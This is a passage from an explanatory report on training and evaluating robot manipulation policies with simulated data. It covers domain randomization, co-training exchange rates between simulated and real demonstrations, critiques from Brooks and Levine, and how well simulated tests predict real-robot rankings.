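| 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.96 m/s² | 1.43 s | The goods stay on |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.49 m/s² | 2.86 s | The goods stay on, but the trip takes twice as long |

The narrow range leaves out the real tray, whose limit is 2.94 m/s². The widest range includes trays as slippery as ice, so the arm moves slowly enough for those on every trip. Because training maximises an average, the policy may also fail in rare cases. If the policy loses 0.1 points per second instead of 0.05, the best acceleration for the widest range rises to 0.66 m/s², and the goods slip on the most slippery 3% of trays.

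Measuring the real friction lets the engineer safely choose a narrower range, which is one reason to calibrate before randomising. Another remedy is to give the policy a memory, so that the robot can start gently and speed up if the camera shows that the goods are staying in place.

*MolmoB0T* varied the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping and camera positions across its 1.7 million demonstrations. In a separate experiment on picking up objects, the real arm did better as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000, but more variety did not always help. Adding more kinds of object improved results in simulation but soon stopped helping in reality, and adding more simulated homes made little difference in either. Each version had only 30 real trials, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

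### From a robot hand to walking robots

OpenAI was an early user of the technique. Its *Robots that learn* describes an arm whose vision system learned only from simulated images with varied colours, backgrounds and textures. In 2018 the company trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation, and in 2019 it trained the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program chose which face to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. The hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team.

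Simulation was more successful with walking. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground in about 20 minutes by running thousands of simulated copies on one graphics processor, and the policy worked on the real robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that large humanoid makers now seem to add reinforcement learning to an older balancing method, and that their robots fall less often as a result. He still advises people to stay three metres away.

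Walking is probably easier to transfer because a walking robot mostly touches only the ground, and its feet have a known shape. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the robot can usually correct the error with its next step. A hand must handle objects of many different shapes, and even a small error can spoil a grasp.

### Picking things up in unfamiliar rooms

Ai2's researchers tested their policy, MolmoBot, on a real arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The test was zero-shot, meaning the rooms and objects were new to MolmoBot and it had never trained on data from a real robot. Each room had ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or a roll of tape in a box, with three trials per task. MolmoBot succeeded in 95 of 120 trials (79.2%). By comparison, π0.5, a policy that the company Physical Intelligence had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded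 in 47 (39.2%).

| Room | MolmoBot (simulated robot data only) | π0.5 (real-world data) |
|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Kitchen | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Office | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The workroom and the bedroom account for 42 of the 48 trials in MolmoBot's lead. The position of the camera explains part of this. In the kitchen, the camera had an over-the-shoulder view, similar to the one in most of the real recordings used to adapt π0.5 to this arm, and the two policies did about equally well. The simulated demonstrations showed the scene from all sides, so MolmoBot depended less on where the camera was. Simulated data has a real advantage in preparing a policy for new viewpoints, because a simulated camera is easy to move. But the kitchen result gives little reason to think that simulation made MolmoBot better at handling objects.

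The researchers also trained a policy with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated data alone, to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. It succeeded in 56 of 120 trials, while the original π0, trained on real-world data, succeeded in 11. This is the study's best evidence that simulated data can replace real demonstrations for simple picking and placing, although the difference in camera positions also affects this comparison.

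Doors were much harder. A version of MolmoBot for a mobile robot opened 77.7% of doors in simulation but succeeded in only two of nine trials on three real doors. The researchers point to hardware faults, which occurred in five of the trials, but both successes were among those five. In the four trials without a fault, the robot hit something with its base twice, reached the limit of its joints once and failed to grasp the handle once. Two of the three doors had the handle on the right, which was uncommon in the training data.

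MolmoBot benefited from some real data. Its visual component had already learned from a large collection of captioned pictures, and the researchers froze it during training to keep it from adapting to the look of the simulator. Ai2 had also calibrated the simulated arm with recordings of the real one pushing and lifting cubes of known weight. The researchers did not use demonstrations on a real robot, which are the expensive kind of real data.

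### An hour of cables, test tubes and pencils

World Labs has tackled harder tasks, but in workspaces that it had recorded first. The simulation company SceniX joined it in July 2026, and a week later World Labs published results from SceniX's method, which it calls real-to-sim-to-real. The team first records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. It rebuilds these in simulation, then runs the same movements there and on the real robot to check that the objects respond alike. It then makes thousands of variations of the reconstructed task, with different lighting, clutter, physics, object positions and camera angles. The team trains the policy on these variations and puts it directly on the real robot.

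World Labs ran five of these policies for an hour each without human intervention:

- Cable: sliding it along a route, plugging it in and unplugging it.
- Power cord: routing it around a refrigerator with two arms.
- Test tubes: grasping them and placing them in tight-fitting positions.
- Markers: picking them out of a pile one at a time.
- Pencils: picking them out of a dense pile one at a time.

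An hour is much longer than most robot videos, and cables are among the hardest objects to simulate. World Labs says the policies ran without failure, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate, or say whether dropping a pencil and picking it up again would count as a failure. If plugging and unplugging the cable took a minute, the robot made 60 attempts in the hour. Even if all 60 succeeded, the failure rate could be up to 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 24 failures in an eight-hour shift. World Labs also doesn't say how many other runs it made, or whether the policies learned by reinforcement or imitation.

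A sixth policy used two arms to pack a box and kept working when the lighting changed. Its task is the closest of the six to a warehouse job, but World Labs reports no hour-long run for it.

World Labs describes all of these policies as trained with "zero real-world training data", which is accurate if it means that the policies learned only from simulated examples. But someone had to record the real scene and demonstrate the real task before the simulation existed, and at the end of the same article World Labs calls the real-world training data "minimal". It doesn't say how many demonstrations it recorded. The results therefore support Antioch's position that a limited amount of real data makes the simulator accurate more than they support the idea that robots need no real data.

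World Labs' results and Ai2's are hard to compare because World Labs reports runs only in workspaces it had reconstructed in simulation. Its policies did harder tasks there, while Ai2's policy did simple tasks in rooms it had never encountered. Ai2's result matters more for a household robot. A warehouse with a fixed packing station could make good use of World Labs' method, provided that rebuilding the simulation for each new product doesn't take too long.

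### Teaching a task with one demonstration

Machenta, a London startup, wants to avoid preparing for each task in advance. Edward Johns, a professor at Imperial College London, and his former PhD student Vitalis Vosylius founded it in late 2025. *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots 'Instantly'* (Koetsier, 2026) calls Machenta's model Vision-Demo-Action. The model trains only on simulated data. According to Dina, it can then do a new task, such as packing a box, after seeing it done once, with no further training. In early experiments in Johns's laboratory, a robot still needed about 30 minutes of extra data collection after a person guided it through the task.

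Neither article gives success rates for the model, so the best evidence is an earlier method by the two founders. In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2025) trained a model to follow demonstrations in general instead of teaching it particular tasks. Their program placed random objects in a simulated scene, chose random points on or near them, and moved a gripper from point to point, sometimes attaching an object to it to simulate a grasp. It then repeated the sequence with the objects in other positions, which produced a set of demonstrations of the same made-up task. The model received all but one and had to predict the movements in the last. Training used roughly 700,000 of these sequences.

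The simulated movements didn't have to be physically possible. The model doesn't need information beforehand about where to grip an object or which way to push it, because a person later shows this by demonstrating the real task. The method therefore depends much less on accurate simulated physics than reinforcement learning does.

On a real arm, the model attempted 16 everyday tasks after two demonstrations of each and succeeded in 142 of 160 trials, or 88.75%. It stacked bowls in all ten trials, hung up a cable in seven and pushed two cans together in five. These trials used the same objects as the demonstrations. With new objects of the same kind, it succeeded in 21 of 40 trials after two demonstrations and in 36 of 40 after four. The two extra demonstrations raised its successes at unplugging an unfamiliar charger from zero to seven in ten trials.

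OpenAI's early arm could already repeat a task, such as stacking blocks, after one demonstration in virtual reality, but Vosylius and Johns showed the idea working on a much wider range of objects. They did use a little real data, fine-tuning the model on a few demonstrations of five other tasks to help it cope with noisy depth cameras. Johns told Business Insider that Machenta's model uses no "single pixel of real-world data", which would remove that step. A customer who wants the robot to pack a new kind of box will still have to show it how.

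### The argument from touch

Brooks thinks that most of the money going into humanoid robots will fail to make them dexterous. He points out that neural networks mastered speech and images with the help of technology for recording, transmitting and replaying sound and pictures, and that nothing comparable exists for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He cites an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, but the importance of touch to people is well established.

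He criticizes training on video, as Figure and Tesla do, and doesn't argue that contact is impossible to simulate. Simulation avoids his objection in one respect, because a simulator calculates every contact force and can store and replay it. However, the forces come from a simplified model of friction, and the real robot may have no sensor that can detect them. Developers of simulation-trained policies acknowledge part of the problem. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid and hinged objects, because soft objects and contact-heavy tasks are harder to simulate, and Vosylius and Johns write that their method lacks the precision for very tight tolerances or complicated contact.

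World Labs' cable and cord runs are evidence that contact isn't always too hard to simulate. A policy trained in simulation handled a cable for an hour, even though a cable bends, rubs against things and has to go into a socket. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes with approval, guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between 1 and 3 cm. Inserting a plug usually requires much greater accuracy.

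But these tasks also suit a robot that relies on its cameras. If the plug misses the socket, the robot can see the miss and try again, so an error in the simulated forces may delay it by only a few seconds. Such an error is more serious when a failed attempt crushes a carton, or when the robot's own hand hides the object from the camera. In a reply to a reader, Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and telling objects apart by feel, which factory workers do all the time. None of World Labs' five tasks requires that, so the runs don't refute his main argument about human-level dexterity.

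So simulation can probably teach the packing arm to find an item, pick it up and put it in the box, all of which a camera can check. Pressing down a flap that is about to tear is harder to teach, because a person would feel the cardboard give before seeing it. *MolmoB0T* suggests collecting real-world data mainly on behaviour that is difficult to simulate or program, and handling damp, creased cardboard would be a good place to start.

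## How much real data is still needed when simulated data is added

In co-training, a developer trains one policy on simulated and real data together. The box-packing arm might learn from 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 that a person recorded by teleoperation in the warehouse. Mellsop's claim that simulation makes developers "sample efficient" depends largely on how much co-training reduces the number of real demonstrations needed. Several research groups have measured this reduction since 2025.

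### One policy, two kinds of data

Co-training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = α *L*(real) + (1 − α) *L*(simulated)

*L*(real) is the policy's average error in imitating the real demonstrations, *L*(simulated) is the same for the simulated ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In practice, the training program draws each example from the real data with probability α and from the simulated data otherwise. (Some papers, including *HyperSim* (2026), attach α to the simulated data instead. Here it always means the real share.)

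When α is 1, the policy learns only from the 50 real demonstrations, and it may memorise them and fail when an item lies somewhere new. When α is 0, the policy never trains on a real example, as with Ai2's MolmoBot. If the engineer just pools the two datasets, α is 50/2,050, or 2.4%. If she raises α to 50%, each real demonstration counts 40 times as much as each simulated one.

Engineers usually choose α by training several policies with different values and testing them on the real robot. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues taught a humanoid robot to move a cup using 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The robot did best when real data made up 1% of the training mix, succeeding 95% of the time. An even split did worse, and success dropped to as low as 60% when the real share fell below 1%.

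This search offsets some of the reduction in real data, because testing six values of α with 20 trials each takes 120 real trials. Picking the best of six noisy results also makes co-training look slightly better than it is.

### An exchange rate

The exchange rate between simulated and real data is the number of simulated demonstrations needed to replace one real demonstration while keeping the policy's success rate the same. In an invented example, the packing arm succeeds in 80% of trials after training on either 200 real demonstrations or a mix of 50 real and 3,000 simulated ones. The 3,000 simulated demonstrations replace 150 real ones, so the exchange rate is 20 to 1. It may be quite different at a success rate of 95%.

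A simplified example shows what determines the rate. Suppose the policy has to learn a single number, the height at which to release an item. People's demonstrations scatter around the right height with a standard deviation of 10 mm, while the simulator consistently puts it 2 mm too high. With *n* real demonstrations and a very large number of simulated ones, minimising the combined loss gives a weighted average of the two heights. Its expected squared error, in square millimetres, is

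α² × 100/*n* + (1 − α)² × 4

With 10 real demonstrations, the best α is 29% and the typical error is 1.7 mm. Reaching that error without simulation would take 35 real demonstrations. With 50 real demonstrations, the best α is 67% and the error matches that of 75 without simulation. In both cases, the simulator replaces 25 real demonstrations (10² divided by 2²), and it would replace no more than that even if it generated millions of examples. If the engineer calibrates it to within 1 mm, it replaces 100.

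A real policy has to learn far more than one number, and a simulator can also supply situations missing from the real data. For those situations, even a rough simulation may be much better than no data.

### What researchers measured

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues trained a robot arm at MIT to push a T-shaped block to a target position using camera images. With 10 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, while the best policy that also used simulated data succeeded in 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, and adding it made the results slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

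Maddukuri and colleagues ran a broader study, with three kitchen tasks for an arm and three tabletop tasks for a humanoid. They recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. They also built a rough simulated version of each task and used it to generate 10,000 demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. Adding the simulated data raised the average success rate from 45.3% to 81.1%. Existing simulated data that wasn't made for these tasks also improved results on all six.

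*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which a robot hand picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. A policy trained from scratch on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 52% of 50 trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised this to 86%. Success reached 90% when the same mixture was used to train a pretrained model, which was at least as good as 1,000 real demonstrations alone. The pretrained model belongs to Industrial Next, the robotics company where the team did the work.

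The table shows the cases in which researchers also tried collecting more real data, which gives an exchange rate.

| Task | Real data only | More real data | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block (Wei and colleagues) | 50 demonstrations: 50% | 150: 100% | 50 plus up to 2,000: 95% |
| Closing a cabinet door (Maddukuri and colleagues) | 50: 10% | 100: 80% | 50 plus 10,000: 100% |
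| Passing a cube between two hands (Maddukuri and colleagues) | 50: 15% | 100: 30% | 50 plus 1,000: 50% |
| Sorting from a conveyor, pretrained model (Liu and colleagues) | 100: 64% or less | 1,000: 90% or less | 100 plus 1,500: 90% |

Simulation replaced nearly 100 real demonstrations for the block, probably more than 50 for the door and the cube, and about 900 for the conveyor. These figures are rough. The door result comes from only ten trials per policy, and even with 50 trials, a measured success rate of 90% could reflect a true rate from 79% to 96%.

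The conveyor figure also favours simulation because, in 26 of the 50 trials, the team changed the lighting, the belt speed or the objects in ways that appeared only in the simulated demonstrations. Recording another 900 demonstrations under the usual lighting teaches a robot little about other lighting. In a smaller comparison, after the team had made the simulated images more realistic, training on 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations gave 17 successes in 24 trials, compared with 16 for training on 100 real ones. In that comparison, each simulated demonstration replaced roughly one real one.

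Co-training doesn't always measurably improve performance. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted two pretrained models to four tabletop tasks, using 20 to 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of each. One of the models, π0.5, which had lost to MolmoBot in Ai2's test, succeeded in 71.9% of pick-and-place trials with real data alone and 68.8% with simulated demonstrations added.

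Shi and colleagues got more out of the same simulator by letting the policy practise in it. After co-training, the policy learned by trial and error in simulation while still imitating the real demonstrations, which kept it from forgetting them. The success rate on picking and placing rose to 81.3%. On opening a drawer, π0.5 went from 0% with real data alone to 10% with co-training and 65% with practice. The averages over all four tasks were:

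| Model | Real data only | Co-training | Co-training, then practice in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

When π0.5 was trained to pick and place objects with no real demonstrations of the task, only simulated ones with many different textures, it succeeded in 10.9% of trials. MolmoBot did far better without real demonstrations, but it trained on 1.7 million simulated ones in many different scenes. A team with one modest simulated scene would probably get better results by spending an afternoon recording real demonstrations.

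NVIDIA uses mixed data on a larger scale. It trained its humanoid model, *GR00T N1* (2025), on real robot recordings, videos of people and synthetic data, then ran it on the same type of humanoid that Maddukuri and colleagues used. Because the model learned from three kinds of data, its success isn't evidence for simulation in particular. The experiments that compared training with and without simulated data are more informative, and several NVIDIA researchers took part in them.

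### When the gains flatten

Testing a policy hundreds of times on a real robot is slow, so Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real world. This let them run 200 trials per policy and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. The success rate rose as they added data from the first simulator, then levelled off. When they used more data from the second simulator, it levelled off at a higher rate.

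They also measured how far the policy's movements were from the correct ones in the stand-in. With *S* simulated and *R* "real" demonstrations, the squared error was roughly proportional to

*S*^(−0.285) × *R*^(−0.587)

Doubling the real data therefore cuts the error by about a third, and doubling the simulated data cuts it by 18%. As simulated data increases, it takes more simulated demonstrations to match one real one. With 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, adding one real demonstration reduces the error about as much as adding 21 simulated ones. With 50 real and 4,000 simulated, matching one real demonstration takes about 165 simulated ones. These figures may still overstate the value of simulated data, because the measured error fell more slowly than the formula predicts at the largest amounts.

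The likely reason is that simulated data mainly fills gaps in the real data, so adding more helps little once those gaps are filled. Wei and colleagues compared a policy's movements on the real robot with its training data. Most of the movements resembled real demonstrations, although the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The policy used simulated behaviour in positions that the real data did not cover.

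Liu and colleagues saw something similar on the conveyor. In one trial, the robot reached for an object in a human-like way and missed. It then chased the object along the belt with the faster, more direct motion of the simulated demonstrations and caught it. The real demonstrations contained few recoveries to imitate because the team had thrown away failed attempts when recording them.

Adding simulated data still helped at amounts of real data that a small team could collect. When Maddukuri and colleagues trained a humanoid on four tasks at once, co-training on simulated and real data raised the success rate from 30.6% to 70.8% with 200 real demonstrations. It still helped with 400, the most they tried.

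### Which mismatches do most harm

Wei and colleagues also deliberately added errors to their simulated data, one type at a time. Shifting the colours did the least harm. Errors in the physics, such as a misplaced centre of mass, and in the task, such as pushing the block to the wrong target, did more harm. Removing the physics mismatch entirely made the policy 15.5% better.

Surprisingly, removing the visual mismatch made the policy perform slightly worse. The two worlds still required different movements because their physics differed, but the policy could no longer tell from the picture which world it was in. Adding a label for the world restored performance. When the physics matched too, identical pictures helped. So an engineer who can't get the physics right should not try too hard to make the simulation look identical to reality.

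Physics mattered less when the robot could grip the object. Success on the cup task stayed at 95% when Maddukuri and colleagues adjusted the simulator's physics to match the real humanoid, but fell to 70% when they left the simulated camera in its default position. A cup mostly stays put once gripped, while the way a block slides depends on its weight and friction throughout the push. For the packing arm, this suggests matching the camera for picking up items and the physics for folding down flaps.

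More realistic images helped mainly when data was scarce. With 20 real and 20 simulated cup demonstrations, using a video model to make the simulated images look real raised success from 48% to 70%. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, it made no difference.

Simulated data from the wrong task can lower a robot's success rate. Maddukuri and colleagues co-trained a humanoid on the two-handed cube task with existing simulated data in which robots used only one arm. With a simulated share of 99%, the humanoid copied the one-armed behaviour and almost never succeeded, whereas training on 50 real demonstrations alone had given a 15% success rate.

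Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on calibration, which is what Antioch sells. They compared a version of their simulator in which they positioned equipment with a tape measure and used the nominal settings with one in which they calibrated the cameras, weighed the objects and fitted the arm's controllers to recordings. Calibration raised success by 18 percentage points on average. Basing the simulated movements on human demonstrations, instead of a motion planner, added another 10 points. Co-training reached 58% success with neither change, barely better than the 52% from real data alone, and 86% with both. Many of the differences in this study are within the margin of error, but the 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

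The pretrained model gained only 10 points from the same improvements. If that pattern holds, customers who start from a good pretrained model will have less reason to pay for very careful calibration, at least for training.

### Rare and dangerous events

Antioch also sells simulated data of failures that would be dangerous or expensive to record, according to The Next Web. For example, if a carton bursts once in every 10,000 boxes and an arm packs 500 boxes a day, recording 100 bursts would take 2,000 working days and ruin 100 cartons of goods. A simulator could produce them in minutes.

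The developer then has to decide how common bursts should be in training. If one simulated demonstration in ten includes a burst, the policy encounters bursts 1,000 times as often as it would in the warehouse. That teaches it to respond to them, but it may also make it handle every carton too cautiously. The right proportion depends on how much a burst costs compared with a slower shift.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested whether simulation can prepare a robot for situations missing from its real data. They removed every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with the object placed there. Co-training raised the humanoid's success from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%. With unfamiliar objects, the humanoid improved from 10% to 80% and the arm from 33% to 50%. This is encouraging, but handling an object in an unusual place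 is much easier than handling a bursting carton.

Engineers calibrate a simulator with recordings, but rare failures leave few of them. A simulator can reliably combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, such as glare from the tape on an upside-down carton. It is less reliable when the rare event involves physics that nobody has measured. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, lists contact, materials and interactions between objects among the things simulators do not fully capture, and a bursting carton involves all three.

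Engineers also have to think of a failure before they can simulate it. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* argues that real-world datasets can contain rare but critical events that programmed models would miss.

Engineers can combine the two approaches. When a carton bursts in the warehouse, the arm's logs record the joint angles, motor currents and camera images. An engineer replays the event in simulation and adjusts the cardboard's strength until the simulated carton bursts too. She then generates a thousand variations with different cartons, items and grips, retrains the policy on them and redeploys it. She repeats the process after each new failure, making the simulator a little more accurate each time.

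However, one burst carton can have several explanations, such as weak cardboard or a gripper that squeezed too hard. If the engineer uses only recordings of failures, cartons in her simulator may also burst too easily, so she should check it against ordinary boxes.

The loop also needs robots already at work. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most robot deployments need large support teams and that their data is worth less than people think. This is a stronger objection to training robots mainly on deployment data, as some companies hope to do, than to using a few logged failures to correct a simulator.

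### Levine's case against substitutes

Levine, a Berkeley robotics researcher who co-founded Physical Intelligence, the maker of π0.5, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data limit what capable models can learn. His examples are simulation, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record movements without a robot. He calls these substitutes sporks, after the utensil that combines a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either.

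He argues that a robot can learn from a substitute only where the substitute overlaps with reality. A behaviour has to be possible in the substitute and work on the real robot, and the model must not treat it as something that applies only in the substitute. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the substitute from reality, so the overlap shrinks. Developers can try to hide the differences, but this also removes information the model could have used. People also have to design the substitute, and their assumptions eventually limit the model. He concludes that substitutes should supplement real data, not replace it.

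Levine argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that a strong model should first be trained on real data, after which it can make good use of simulation. He gave the example of a pilot in a flight simulator, who concentrates on what carries over to real flights because she knows she will later have to fly passengers. A model trained on several kinds of data is only optimized to do well on each of them, so it has no reason to focus on what carries over.

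One reader objected under the essay that real data is obviously the best training data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The reader gave the example of a tennis player, who can get quite good with drills before facing strong opponents. Levine replied that quite a few readers had called the essay obvious, about half meaning obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. Another reader pointed out that teleoperation is also imperfect, because the robot learns to work the way a person does when steering a robot.

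The experiments support parts of Levine's argument. Wei and colleagues found that good policies distinguish simulation from reality, and that hiding the difference hurts performance when the physics differs. They also found that adding simulated data eventually stops helping unless the developer adds real data too. Liu and colleagues' pretrained model lost less from a poorly calibrated simulator than the policy they trained from scratch, which fits Levine's view that strong models make better use of substitutes for real data. That view also fits a finding from his own company, reported in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), that robots began to learn from videos of people as their real robot data became more varied.

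But the policies that could tell simulated data from real data still benefited from the simulated data, sometimes enormously, so recognising a simulation evidently doesn't stop a model from learning from it. The evidence that simulation can supplement real data is therefore strong, and Levine agrees that it can. *Position*, a 2024 paper, is more sceptical and argues that scaling up simulators is neither necessary nor sufficient for general-purpose robots. The plateau that Wei and colleagues found is consistent with the claim that it isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary may be true for a company that can afford to record all the real data it needs, but is little help to other companies.

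Levine is mainly concerned with very capable, general models, and these experiments don't test models at that level. The largest real dataset in any of the comparisons had 1,000 demonstrations, and each policy learned at most a handful of tasks. Some of the comparisons started from π0.5, which had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. A warehouse operator who adapts such a model with 50 demonstrations and a simulator needs very little real data of her own because Physical Intelligence has already trained the model on so much.

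## Whether simulated tests predict real performance

Suppose the warehouse operator has to choose one of three versions of her packing policy for the morning shift. She only needs to know which is best, not exactly how many boxes each will pack. A simulator that makes every version look 30 points worse than it is would still lead her to the right choice. According to World Labs, a simulation can be useful without matching real success rates, as long as it leads to the same decisions. If that is right, testing may be the stronger part of Antioch's case, because ranking policies requires less accuracy from a simulator than teaching a robot to handle cardboard.

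### Scoring a simulator

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot. The simplest measure is the gap, which is the average difference between a policy's simulated and real success rates. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a rising straight line. If *R*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ are the real and simulated success rates of policy *i*, and *R̄* and *S̄* are their averages, then

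*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √(Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² × Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²)

A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right.

Some ranking errors are more serious than others, and mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes this into account. For each policy, the researcher finds the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and records the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs (or zero if there are none). The MMRV is the average of these numbers.

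The table shows three invented policies in three invented simulators.

| | A | B | C | Gap | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 90% | 80% | 40% | | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 50% | 10% | 30 points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 83% | 87% | 40% | 4.7 points | 0.96 | 0.50 | 6.7 points |
| Simulator 3 | 95% | 45% | 40% | 13.3 points | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |

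Simulator 1 ranks the policies perfectly, but if a customer requires 85% success, an engineer who trusts its numbers will reject all three. Simulator 2 has by far the smallest gap, but it would lead her to install B and get 80% instead of 90%. With Simulator 3 she would correctly install A, but she would think B is barely better than C, when it is twice as good. So a company that reports only one of these measures may be hiding a serious weakness, perhaps without knowing it.

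### Ranking policies in rebuilt scenes

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real tests at the University of Washington and Princeton in *PolaRiS*. Levine, who argued against substitutes in training, is a co-author. They filmed each workspace for a few minutes and used software to turn the video into a realistic three-dimensional scene, which typically took less than 20 minutes of a person's time. They built six scenes for tasks such as stacking blocks and putting tape in a container. Each policy made 20 attempts in each real workspace and 50 in its simulated copy, with partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting.

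The correlation averaged 0.9 across the six workspaces, with a low of 0.81. The study compared only a handful of policies, including π0 and π0.5, so a correlation of 0.81 in a single workspace could be due to chance, but the agreement across all six is more convincing.

They got this result with very little calibration, using Isaac Sim's default contact settings and the manufacturer's settings for the arm, and letting users estimate objects' weights. This is awkward for Antioch, since a customer who only wants to rank policies on simple, rigid objects may not need a carefully calibrated simulator.

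Simulated images affected performance more than simulated physics did. In a separate check on three tasks, a policy that received real camera images did just as well when the arm followed simulated movements. When it received simulated images and the arm moved normally, its performance fell by about 25%. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes before testing it. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and too much training lowered it again. The engineer would therefore test a slightly altered copy of her policy but install the original.

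More simulated trials don't make up for a poor simulation. Jain and colleagues also ran each policy 4,500 times in Libero, a popular older benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the real robot and others performed badly.

World Labs tested whether simulation could track a policy as it improved. The task was to pick up a cube with one robot arm, pass it to the other and put it down. The team took several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different stages of training, and ran each one 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. In half of the trials, the cube started outside the range of positions covered in training.

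World Labs reports that the checkpoints that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and that failures occurred in similar parts of the workspace in both. For example, near the limit of its range, the policy gripped the cube close to the cube's edge and almost failed, both in simulation and on the robot. An engineer can use this kind of agreement to decide what training data to make next.

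World Labs published charts of these results but no correlation figure. The experiment is also limited by having only 100 real trials. With 50 trials in each half, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 10 points. The real trials could therefore confirm which of two checkpoints was better only if their success rates differed by about 20 points or more. The simulated rates are far more precise because each comes from 1,000 trials, but that doesn't help in checking them against real performance.

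*DREAM* (2026), which also rebuilds real scenes, reports results similar to Simulator 1's. It compared checkpoints of three kinds of policy on two tasks, including packing fruit. The correlations between simulated and real performance were 0.98 and 0.99, with no ranking errors, but the policies did worse in simulation than on the real robot. An engineer could use these simulations to choose a policy, but the simulated success rates aren't accurate enough to promise to a customer.

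### Four simulators and one leaderboard

RoboArena is a network of evaluators who compare general-purpose policies on real robot arms of the same design. It publishes a leaderboard, so simulator developers can check their rankings against it without running real trials themselves.

| Simulator | How it works | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PolaRiS* | Physics engine, scenes rebuilt from video | 0.98 | Not given |
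| *RoboWorld* | Video model | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| *RoboLab* | Physics engine, scenes assembled from a library | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| *MolmoSpaces* (picking up objects) | Physics engine, large library of scenes | 0.96 | 0.98 |

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most surprising of these because it has no physics engine. It uses a video model trained on recordings of real robots. The model starts from a photograph of a real scene and generates what the cameras would show after the policy's first movement. The policy uses the generated pictures to choose its next movement, and this repeats for 30 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scores the video from 0 to 5. The researchers tested eight policies and made 4,186 videos, using only 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

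Individual videos are much less reliable than the ranking. Objects often break up or change shape when the gripper touches them. The scoring system partly compensates by giving partial credit for what the policy did before the video went wrong. GPT-4o also gave scores about one point higher than people did on roughly 100 videos, and it sometimes reported success when nothing had moved. These errors affect good and bad policies alike, so they mostly cancel out when the researchers average hundreds of videos per policy. Averaging would not help an engineer who wants to know why her robot dropped a particular carton.

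Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting pictures to look like mine tunnels, disaster sites and other places where testing is difficult. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. But RoboArena's trials didn't take place in mine tunnels, so this shows only that changing the background left the ranking much the same, not how the robots would perform in a real mine.

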